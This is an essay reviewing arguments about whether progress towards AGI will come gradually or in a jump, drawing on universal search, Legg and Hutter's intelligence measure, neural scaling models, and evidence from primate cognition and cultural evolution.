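Ruthenis's reason is that the world is organized in levels, such as particles, cells, markets and stories. Each level follows its own rules, and knowing the rules at one level doesn't give you those at the next. A mind smaller than the world has to rely on summaries, so it needs to form new concepts and reason with them, whatever they turn out to be. Ruthenis thinks humans can do this for any subject, with pen and paper to make up for limited memory, but he thought the language models of 2023 could not. If someone tells a model that the made-up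 word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2. Ruthenis calls this a very limited kind of learning, because the model already has a slot for a variable's name and value. He suspects that language models do everything this way, with a huge stock of ready-made procedures and no means of making new ones.

A commenter replied that the threshold for Turing completeness is extremely low, since even Rule 110 and computers with a single instruction meet it, and that there is no higher threshold of universality. A machine that can run any program still needs useful programs to run. If cognition is similar, the neural networks of 1995 might already have been past the threshold, and all the work since then might have been a slow search for good things for them to do.

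Ruthenis answered that general intelligence needs a second ingredient, a way of planning that can use a new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. Suppose you had forgotten noughts and crosses, and someone explained the rules and gave you an hour to think. Without playing a practice game, you would work out that the centre square is valuable and easily beat an opponent who moved at random. He also thinks such planning is useful only to a mind that already knows a great deal. Otherwise, he said, the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have worked.

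The reply makes the argument more plausible as psychology, but it gives up most of its mathematical support. Cook could prove that Rule 110 is Turing-complete because Turing completeness has an exact definition. Nobody has defined Ruthenis's second ingredient exactly enough to show that a system can't have 90% of it. The commenter also pointed out that researchers had repeatedly combined planning with fully general ways of representing the world, and that better results had mostly come from other improvements.

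A binary property can also arrive without a jump in ability. Memory, knowledge and skill at forming concepts could all rise smoothly until the system can handle any subject, and it might then be only slightly better than the previous version. Ruthenis partly agrees. He says the general component could start with little computing power and the system's older habits could often override it, so outsiders could hardly tell a weak AGI from an advanced system that isn't one. But he expects this stage to be short or to go unnoticed. Developers already give their models enormous amounts of compute, so a general component might pass through the weak stage within a few steps of a single training run.

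Ruthenis's prediction that a system short of AGI wouldn't contribute novel research results has become easier to check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists AI results that include a computer-verifiable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Either the systems behind such results are AGIs that crossed the threshold without the sudden rise in every ability that he expected, or systems short of AGI can do original research. He could still fall back on his stricter test, inventing a whole new field of science, but he admitted that only a strongly superintelligent AGI would pass it.

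### A method that can solve almost anything

Full generality has been available on paper since 1973, when the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method now called universal search. Suppose you have two programs for solving a puzzle and don't know which is faster. You can run them side by side and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the better one. Universal search, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, extends this idea to every possible program. A program *l* bits long gets a fraction 2^−*l* of the computing time, so shorter programs get more. If some program of that length can solve the problem in time *t*, including the time to check the answer, universal search takes at most

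2^*l* × *t*

The method works for any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a proof or a route shorter than some limit. The factor 2^*l* depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so theorists can call the method optimal "up to a constant". But the constant can be enormous. If the right program is 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, and takes one second to run, the bound is 2^100 seconds, about three trillion times the age of the universe.

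Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a method that avoids the multiplying factor and doesn't need answers to be easy to check. It searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the problem, and spends most of its time running the one with the best proven time limit. For a problem *x*, and any program *p* with a proven limit *t*(*x*), it takes at most

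5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (time needed to compute the limit) + *c*

where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*. For large enough problems, this is often only about five times as long as the best provable program takes. The catch is that *c* doubles with every extra bit in the proof that the method has to find. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous". Either kind of constant, according to *The New AI*, may make universal search infeasible in practice.

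Universal search weakens the analogy with Turing completeness. Half a century ago, Levin described a method that can solve any problem in principle, so that ability can't be the hard part of AGI. His method lacks efficiency, which comes in degrees.

Those degrees don't have to be small, though. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, stresses that each wasted bit in the way a machine writes its programs doubles the search time. An idea that saved 30 bits would therefore make the search about a billion times faster. Levin suspects, though he calls it only a feeling, that people have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing, because they prove theorems that evolution never prepared them for. No one yet knows whether some algorithm for hard search problems is so good that no rival can beat it by a factor of ten, even on selected cases. If such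 an algorithm exists and is far from anything in use, finding it could produce an enormous jump.

If only hardware improved, progress would be very gradual. With 10^26 steps, comparable to the arithmetic in a very large training run, Levin's method could find programs of up to about 86 bits. If compute then grew fourfold a year, that limit would rise by two bits a year, and reaching programs of 1,000 bits would take more than 450 years. Engineers would have a long chain of slightly better systems, all useless for most purposes. Genewein and colleagues say that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually all realistic domains, and that advances come from searching more efficiently, for example with better starting assumptions and rules of thumb. The mathematics doesn't determine how large the next such advance will be.

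### A scale from random to perfect

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single number for how generally intelligent an agent is. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

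The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
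- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. If an agent's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe, its score rises by 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. The same improvement in a 20-bit environment adds about a thousandth as much.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the scale with a series of simple agents.

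| Agent | How it chooses | Something it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | Any pattern at all |
| Basic | Usually takes the action that has paid best after the current observation | A game that rewards doing the opposite of last time |
| Two-back | The same, but remembers the last two steps | A game where a poor move now pays off next turn |
| Two-forward | Also adds up the next two expected rewards | Plans that take longer to pay off |
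| AIXI | Weighs every computable environment and every future | Nothing that any agent could gain on average, but no computer can run it |

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below the basic agent because it can do only one complicated thing. From basic to two-forward, each agent generalizes the one before it by remembering or planning slightly more. The earlier agents are literally slightly less general predecessors of the later ones, which is a problem for the view that generality can't come in degrees.

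The scale doesn't show that the same holds near human level. Legg and Hutter obtained a continuous number by adding up scores, so treating the continuity as a discovery about intelligence would be circular. They also say that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents ranks higher, and that they don't know how well humans would do. The score can't be computed exactly, and the ranking of agents can change if complexity is measured with a different kind of computer. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal, though it welcomes the range of environments.

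The measure's most serious limitation is that it ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter did this deliberately, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But this means an agent that took a billion years over each move could have a nearly perfect score. AGI has to work on computers that people can build, and a small gain in efficiency could make a useless system useful.

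*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses their measure to describe intelligence as a continuum. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the level of a median human. Further along is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything, and AIXI is at the far end. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are superhuman in many respects and mainly lack breadth. If so, the systems just before it would also be superhuman at many tasks.

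Genewein and colleagues say that the measure rises smoothly with compute "given ideal algorithms", but that the abilities of real systems may be jagged and their progress uneven. Developers don't have ideal algorithms, so the score can rise sharply at the same amount of compute when they replace a poor algorithm with a better one. A continuous scale is compatible with efficiency gains that come mostly from many small changes or mostly from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Genewein and colleagues think past gains came mostly from small changes. In experiments on language models, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was responsible for most of the gain they could explain.

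### Does more power need more complexity?

A theorem that Legg proved in 2006 might seem to guarantee a chain. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The theorem is that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

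K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

where K is again the length of the shortest program in bits, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. So a predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. A program runs the predictor at each step and writes down the opposite of its guess. This program is only the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence it generates is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

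Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact. Some predictor of about 1,021 bits, plus a constant, can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits. One can imagine a series of such predictors, each a few bits longer than the last and able to learn a few more sequences.

Engineers have little reason to climb this ladder of increasingly complex predictors. Legg found that, with unlimited time and data, a single simple predictor can learn any sequence whose *n*th digit, for all large enough *n*, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. For the hundredth digit, that limit is about 10^30 steps, so more complex predictors are needed only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute. The simple predictor is also impractical, because to guess the 101st digit it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total.

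Legg notes that the same proof works if complexity includes computing time, which brings the result closer to engineering. This version implies that a predictor with limited computing time will always miss some pattern that takes little more computation to generate than the predictor takes to run, so no practical system is completely general. But someone has to construct that pattern specifically to make the predictor fail, and such patterns may not matter in science or business. The theorem also sets no limit on the gap between one system and the next, so it doesn't rule out a laboratory following a 1,000-bit predictor with a million-bit one.

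Another of Legg's conclusions gives some indirect support to the idea that AGI will have gradual predecessors. He proved that beyond a certain complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, mathematicians can't prove the full power of any particular predictor. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. People who work by experiment usually build many versions that half work, as the makers of early steam engines did. But the proof again depends on sequences that are practically impossible to compute, so it doesn't rule out a neat theory of everything an AGI would need to predict.

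### One simple algorithm

That possibility matters for another argument for a jump. If the core of intelligence is a simple algorithm, researchers might find it in one step, and because intelligence is so valuable, that step could be very large. AI Impacts lists some reasons for thinking the core is simple. Evolution found human intelligence fairly quickly. The mental moves needed to play Go may be enough for a large class of intellectual work, given some way to handle different contexts. Deep learning may already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and adjustment.

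The last reason could lead to the opposite conclusion. If researchers already have the algorithm, no single discovery is left to cause the jump, and the remaining progress will probably follow the growth of hardware. So the argument supports a jump mainly for people who think the core is simple and still undiscovered.

AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions often caused jumps. These conditions are reasonable, but AI Impacts hadn't sorted its cases by simplicity when it wrote this, and it later counted jumps and found them more common than it had assumed.

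Universal search suggests a different answer. This simple algorithm can solve an enormous range of problems, but its discovery changed very little because the first version was far too slow. *Algorithmic Information Theory* credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which involved choosing the programming language carefully, training on easier problems first and reusing pieces of earlier solutions. If the core of AGI has a similar history, people will spend years making the algorithm fast enough after they find it. This reason to expect gradual progress would be much weaker if a simple algorithm were also efficient from the start, which Levin's open question leaves possible.

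Ruthenis's version has a simple core and a large store of knowledge. He thinks the core is useful only on top of that knowledge, and that language models have already acquired much of the knowledge without the core. Adding the core could then have a very large effect immediately. The systems before AGI would be knowledgeable and useful, but poor at anything really new.

### Problems with no halfway point

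*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues for a possible jump without assuming that intelligence is simple. It distinguishes between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Chess is well-structured, because a player knows the legal moves and can recognize a win. With an ill-structured problem, such as what to do about climate change, much of the work is deciding what the problem is and what would count as progress. Roitblat thinks building general intelligence is an ill-structured problem.

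He compares it to the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. A full board can be covered in more than 12 million ways, and someone who tries arrangements on the damaged board one at a time learns almost nothing from each failure. The dominoes can't cover the damaged board, because each one covers a square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Someone who hasn't thought about colours isn't close to finding this answer.

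Roitblat says progress on general intelligence may be discontinuous in the same way. It could seem to stall until someone makes a discovery, and the necessary ideas may work either fully or not at all. Once people have those ideas, general intelligence might be only a small step away.

His own examples suggest that an insight can arrive suddenly while the systems built on it improve slowly. He credits backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, with making many-layered networks practical. Those networks then took decades to become good at most things. He also says that expert computer chess was practically impossible until someone thought to treat the game as a branching tree of moves. Even then, programs needed better algorithms and faster computers, and the best programs' ratings rose fairly smoothly for decades.

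The puzzle is also unusual because it has a yes-or-no answer, whereas a system that can handle half of the problems in a new field is useful even if it lacks an idea needed for the rest. Roitblat would reply that such a system may only be matching patterns that people supplied. He said that current models couldn't solve insight problems with no known answer. The AI proofs of 2026 count against that prediction for mathematics, but not for the ill-structured problems he cares about most.

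### Many small jumps

Abrupt learning and smooth progress can also occur in the same system. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) suggests that a neural network's knowledge is made of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some pieces help with a large share of the training data and others with very little, and the network learns the most useful ones first. If usefulness falls off from piece to piece according to a power law, the network's total error also falls according to a power law as the network grows.

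Suppose, for example, that each question in a test needs exactly one skill, and that skill number *k* is needed for a fraction 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the questions. The first skill is then needed for half of them, the second for a sixth, and the third for a twelfth. A model answers a question correctly if and only if it has the skill. After it has learned the first *n* skills, its error rate is 1/(*n* + 1).

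| Skills learned | Error rate | Fall in error from the next skill, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.7 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.0001 |

If a network's size sets how many skills it can hold, a network ten times as large makes about a tenth as many errors, and a graph of error against size looks almost perfectly smooth. When the network becomes large enough to learn the hundredth skill, it goes from getting every question of that type wrong to getting every one right, but its overall error falls only from 1% to 0.99%.

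Michaud and colleagues built an artificial version of this situation, in which a network had to learn hundreds of small, separate tasks that appeared with very different frequencies. It learned individual tasks abruptly, while its average error followed a smooth power law. This shows that the explanation can work. It is harder to establish whether the abilities of large language models divide up so neatly, which requires experiments on the models themselves.

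The model seems to favour a gradual progression to AGI. If AGI needs thousands of separate skills and none matters much more than the rest, each added skill will make a system only slightly more general, and developers will build many systems that have most of the skills.

That conclusion depends on the skills being independent. In the example, each question needs one skill, but real work often needs many at once, so performance can jump when a system learns the last of them. A skill could also help a system learn others, as the ability to form and use new concepts would in Ruthenis's account. The hundredth skill might then lead to the next thousand, even though learning it lowered the error on the training data by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

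The training data are also a poor guide to which skills matter most for AGI. People rarely write down the whole process of founding a new science, so the skills needed for it might affect only a tiny share of the training text. A smooth error curve makes it unlikely that the model has just gained a skill that matters for much of that text, but doesn't rule out its having gained one that is rare in the text and decisive for AGI.

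## What human and animal minds show

Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has observed, so people on both sides of the debate appeal to human evolution. The argument for a jump is that humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet humans have since flown to the Moon while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) dates that split to about six million years ago, and the split between apes and monkeys to between 24 and 29 million years ago. In AI Impacts' version of the argument, evolution seems to have hit a jump in what intelligence achieves, if not in intelligence itself, somewhere near the human level, so AI research might hit one too.

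Yudkowsky also argued in 2021 that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if a modest number of extra genes turned an ape's brain into one that can learn metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics, there must be some way to add competence in many fields at once. Selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people happened to produce such a brain. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of humanity's effect on the environment.

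That comparison combines two questions: whether there were minds between ape and human, and whether their effects were also intermediate. The answers could differ, and a yes to the first alone should not much reassure anyone who hopes to anticipate AGI.

### Minds in between

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, so comparing the two living species leaves out the extinct species between that ancestor and us. A chimpanzee's brain volume is about 400 cubic centimetres. *Australopithecus*, which walked upright more than three million years ago, had about 450, *Homo erectus* had around 900, and living humans have about 1,350. If the extinct species had survived, the gap between humans and other animals would look much less abrupt.

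Neuron counts also suggest continuity. In the 2021 debate, Shulman cited work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel on how a brain's mass grows with its number of neurons, *n*:

rodents: mass ∝ *n*^1.6
primates: mass ∝ *n*^1.1

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another rodent's is about 40 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another primate's is only about 13 times as heavy. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size. An elephant's brain is about two and a half times as heavy as a human's and has three times as many neurons, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which seems to play a large part in controlling the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, though it has half the mass.

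On this evidence, a human brain is a large primate brain, and the neuron counts don't require a new design after the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's position is compatible with this. As Cotra understood him, he placed the important innovation much earlier, between the dinosaurs and the primates or birds whose brains scaled well. Shulman thought even that innovation looked more like better hardware, since primates and birds pack their neurons more densely. Cotra then asked why Yudkowsky expected AI's equivalent innovation to be still to come, when it might already have happened with the invention of neural networks or backpropagation.

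But if humans are scaled-up apes, a jump could come from scale alone. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. At the fourfold yearly growth that Shah and colleagues cite, training compute triples in under ten months. If a model three times as large also needed three times as much data, it would need nine times the compute, which would take about 19 months to reach. If AI gains as much from size as primates apparently did, the whole distance from chimpanzee to human might fit between two or three generations of models.

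AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. Extra hardware would cause a jump only if the opportunity to use it opened suddenly. This argument works better against a sudden jump than against a fast climb, because an industry can spend heavily all along and still cover the last stretch in a year. It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from brain size. Shulman noted that among living people, brain volume has a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with measures of cognitive ability.

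### General ability in mice

As brains grew larger over evolution, they might have gained only more special-purpose tricks. A digging wasp measures its burrow before putting a larva and prey inside, and if it is interrupted partway through, it has to start the whole routine again. If apes just have a larger collection of such routines, the fossil series provides little evidence about generality.

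*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence that other animals have general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, *g*, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores. In mice and rats, the figure is generally 30% to 40%. The standard mouse tests include learning to fear a signal, telling odours apart and finding the way through water. Mice with a high *g* were better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. Training the working memory of mice raised their *g*. In rhesus macaques, one factor accounted for 48% of the variation across six tasks.

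Several biologists and psychologists doubted that such a factor is a mental ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, called it "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Burkart and colleagues themselves describe a model in which the factor could appear without any general ability. Several mental processes start out independent but help each other develop as the animal grows up, so an animal that is good at one becomes good at the others.

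The percentages are also less impressive than they look. With five tests, the largest factor must account for at least 20% of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common, and small samples push the figure up. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that earlier searches for a general factor typically used fewer than 20 animals and often found correlations below 0.25 between tasks. *A Modular Mind?* reports that one factor was not enough to explain the differences between individual chimpanzees. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* gives more support to a general factor, reporting that most birds tested so far, except song sparrows, resemble mice and humans.

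Even firm evidence of *g* in mice would leave the main question open, because it would describe how mice differ from each other, not how far a chimpanzee is above a mouse or below a person. An ability that every member of a species has, as nearly all people have language, barely affects *g*. The animal studies don't measure the steps between species, but they make it plausible that some general ability is much older than humans, which counts against the idea that generality appeared from nothing in the last six million years.

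### What toddlers do better

In the best-known direct comparison of species, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on all of them.

Herrmann and colleagues gave children, chimpanzees and orangutans ten tasks about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that works, and six social tasks, which included copying a demonstrated solution and understanding what someone was trying to do. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans 59%. Chimpanzees did better than the children at following a reward when cups swapped places, adding up quantities and using a stick to reach food.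 On the social tasks, the children scored 74% and the two ape species between 33% and 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have an early, specialized set of skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire everything else.

The experiment compared the children with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. A ten-year-old child would beat any ape on most of these tasks, and the experiment can't show how much of that later lead comes from culture and how much from a larger brain that takes years to train. Having human experimenters may also have made the social tasks harder for the apes.

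A follow-up study by Schmitt and colleagues cast doubt on the tests. It gave them to 13 macaques and five baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to those of the great apes. Chimpanzees have brains several times as large as macaques do, but they beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, and in none of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* later found that ravens do about as well as apes on a similar set of tests. Either social intelligence hardly changed for 25 million years and then rose sharply in the human line, or the tests can't detect improvements that came before humans. Schmitt and colleagues allow for the second reading, because the tasks were designed around skills that are special to humans and may understate both the abilities of other primates and the differences between them. That reading seems safer,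 since great apes recognize themselves in mirrors and monkeys generally don't, so something changed between them that the tests missed.

More recent work has found weak forms of some abilities that looked uniquely human. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that three captive bonobos pointed to a hidden treat more often when their human partner hadn't seen where it was. The same year, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues found that wild bonobos combine calls into pairs whose meaning depends on their parts, and that one call sometimes modifies the other. Neither ability comes close to a child's, but a chain of predecessors should contain weak forms like these.

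### Culture and its threshold

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, summarized the 2021 disagreement as two stories about these skills. In one, evolution happened to produce the core of general reasoning, and our ancestors went from "banana classifiers to spaceship builders". In the other, brains merely reached a threshold at which culture could accumulate, and people were able to build spaceships because of that accumulated culture.

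The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the fullest defence of the second story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that a person without inherited knowledge is not much more capable than an ape. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, where Aboriginal people lived well. Their brains were no worse than anyone else's, but they didn't know how to get enough food there or prepare it properly. *The cultural evolution of technology*, which Henrich wrote with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, recounts how humans began to spread from Africa about 60,000 years ago and by 10,000 years ago occupied every land habitat except Antarctica and some remote islands. They could do this because they inherited the know-how to make spears, clothing, boats and fire. No other species has adapted to so many environments.

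There is a simple reason why culture might have a threshold. Suppose people pass a skill along a chain, and each learner copies it correctly with probability *p*. The expected number of people in the chain who have the skill is then

1 / (1 − *p*)

| Chance of copying correctly | Expected number who have the skill |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo draws on experiments by Lewis and Laland to point out that raising the chance that a skill is passed on successfully from 90% to 95% doubles the length of the chain of people who learn it from one another. The longer a skill survives, the more chances people have to improve it, so a small gain in memory or attention could greatly increase what a group knows. A reader objected that skills differ in difficulty. People can copy a way of catching fish long before they can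 copy a way of building houses, so the number of skills in circulation might rise smoothly even if each one has its own sharp threshold.

On this account, there could have been many intermediate minds, each a slightly better learner than the last, and the effects on the world could still have arrived late and quickly. *Homo erectus* spread from Africa to eastern Asia, farther than any ape, so some intermediate minds did have intermediate effects. But its handaxes changed very little over more than a million years. Most of the difference between humans' and chimpanzees' effects on the world arose in the last ten thousand years, with no obvious change in the human brain.

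Christiano guessed that humans were smart enough to build a civilization over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution took to improve their minds noticeably. If humans had been slower, a smarter successor would have overtaken them, and if they had been faster, a less intelligent predecessor would have built one first. On this account, the first species to build a civilization was bound to be only just capable of it. By the same reasoning, the first AGI would be only slightly better than the systems before it.

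One commenter on the debate was still puzzled that general reasoning and the ability to support culture seem to have appeared at about the same time, which looks like a coincidence if they are separate. The commenter also thought individual scientists and inventors have made too much of the progress for culture to explain all of it. Henrich could answer that those scientists also relied on culture, because they learned from other people's books.

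### One mutation or many

Language is the strongest candidate for an ability that arrived all at once. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue in *Why Only Us* (2016) that the core of human language is one operation, called Merge, which combines two items into a new unit. A speaker can combine "red" with "apple", then combine "eat" with the result, and so on without limit. They argue that an unlimited operation can't exist in part, so Merge probably came from a single small genetic change in one person, before humans left Africa. In their account, the change helped that person think before it helped people talk, so it was useful even when nobody else had it.

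If they are right, open-ended language first appeared in one person, with almost no intermediate stage before it. That person's immediate predecessors would have had nearly the same brain but a far smaller range of thought.

Bart de Boer and colleagues tested the evolutionary half of this argument in 2020 by comparing the probability of a single large mutation with that of several smaller ones. Most new mutations disappear by chance, even when they help. A mutation that gives its carrier 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through the population, by a standard approximation. A mutation with a huge benefit is much more likely to spread if it occurs, but not by enough to offset how rare such mutations are. De Boer and colleagues found that the most likely history was a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

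Their result depends on an assumption about how often large beneficial mutations occur. It removes one reason for thinking that Merge appeared in a single step, but it doesn't show that Merge came in stages. A linguist can define Merge in one line, but a brain may need several mechanisms to carry it out, such as memory for the units already built, and each could have evolved separately. If they did, there were once people with limited syntax, who have left no trace.

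### What evolution was selecting for

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length Christiano's main reply to the argument from apes. The reply would hold even if the human jump was real and large. He argues that chimpanzees did not evolve by competing to make tools, do science or pass on knowledge, so a simple change might make them much better at all three. A trait that nobody is selecting for can change very quickly, in animals and in technology. Evolution does not select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and passing on knowledge does little for the individual who does it, even if it helps the group a lot. AI developers are trying to build useful systems all along, so they should find the useful intermediate version that evolution skipped. AI Impacts also concludes that it should be possible to make something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that is humanlike but somewhat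 worse.

Christiano also argued that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from human evolution. Let *q* be the probability someone would have given his explanation beforehand. Even if intelligence is an ordinary technology that improves smoothly when people work on it, the human record had at least a probability *q* of looking abrupt. Its abruptness can therefore multiply the odds of a jump to AGI by at most 1/*q*. Someone who starts from Shah's 5% and gives Christiano's explanation a 50% chance can at most double the odds, which raises the probability to about 9.5%. To get from 5% to 50% on this evidence alone, they would have to give the explanation at most about a 5% chance of being right.

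Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, gradualists say that circumstances were different for evolution, set aside the one known case, and return to an intuition that progress is smooth. He wanted them to say which curve relates brains to abilities, and how it would change if somebody selected for usefulness. He accepted that generality would rise somewhat differently if people aimed at it, and he already saw signs of this in GPT-3 and MuZero. Their generality was "weirdly shallow", less deep than a chimpanzee's but covering many kinds of text or many games that no chimpanzee could manage. But he denied that this pattern must continue until AI has transformed the economy, because somebody might find the deeper kind of generality first.

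To test whether evolution had really missed anything, Ngo asked why no other species has culture like ours, and gave rough probabilities for which explanation matters most. He gave 45% to the explanation that selection doesn't directly favour advanced cultural skills in animals with weaker minds, since a speaker needs a listener who has reason to trust it. He gave 40% to such skills being of little use to those animals, and 15% to the skills being too complex for them to acquire. Only the first explanation supports Christiano. If culture is of little use or out of reach until other abilities are nearly human, an engineer who aimed for it from the start would also see little benefit until late.

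Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. By a simple change he meant, roughly, one that 100,000 years of moderate selection could produce. He gave 30% to the further claim that AI researchers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. A reader multiplied the two to get 15%, and concluded that Ngo should be about 85% confident that Christiano's reply fails. Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a jump. He explained that by the time an argument is several levels deep, he has lost confidence that it is about the right thing. That is reasonable, and the 85% would in any case be the chance that a rebuttal fails, not the chance of a jump.

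Shah rejected Ngo's framing of the problem. He imagined a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of studying physics and learns it much faster than a beginner would. A graph of their skill would show a sharp jump in algebra but not in physics. It would be odd to say that the physicist had overlooked algebra, since they hadn't been trying to learn it. Shah thought that evolution, similarly, hadn't been selecting for culture, so how clever AI researchers are matters less than whether they judge their systems by usefulness, which they do.

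The cleanest test would be to breed monkeys for signs of progress towards a technological civilization. Christiano's argument implies that they would get there much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they wouldn't. Two species of orangutan offer a very weak substitute. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where living conditions were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that more opportunity to learn from others selects for better minds, and that the benefit begins well below the human level. However, the study compares only two species, which also differ in other ways.

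### From one history to engineered systems

Even if culture explains the human jump, AI might or might not make a similar one. In the 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that it won't. He is responding to the argument that evolution slowly built the learning human brain, which then improved human abilities much faster than evolution could. Training might likewise build something inside an AI that improves much faster than training can improve it. Pope answers that animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes but lose almost all of it when they die, because genes can't carry it. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, progress accelerated enormously. AI training has no such loss to fix, because it stores what a model learns in the model's parameters, and developers can use the same data again for the next model.

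*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that our ancestors may already have had ways around the genetic bottleneck and used them as far as was useful. Burkart and colleagues note, for example, that young orangutans avoid things they haven't seen their mothers or other familiar orangutans handle. If our ancestors were already doing this, something else must have made learning from others more valuable. One possibility is that each person who held an idea began passing it to more than one other person on average. Ideas can then spread and evolve on their own, whereas below that rate every idea eventually dies out. If that happened, the important event was the start of a new kind of search that ran on many brains and outlived all of them, and removing the genetic bottleneck from AI doesn't rule out another such event.

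Both accounts are guesses about an event that happened only once, but Pope seems right that AI has already passed one threshold. Language models start with much of what humans have written, while chimpanzees had no comparable store of knowledge to learn from. Shah has also suggested that humans needed social learning because their brains are small and their lives short, and AI has neither limit. AI systems may still reach a second threshold, where they add to this store of knowledge, and learn from each other's additions, faster than people do.

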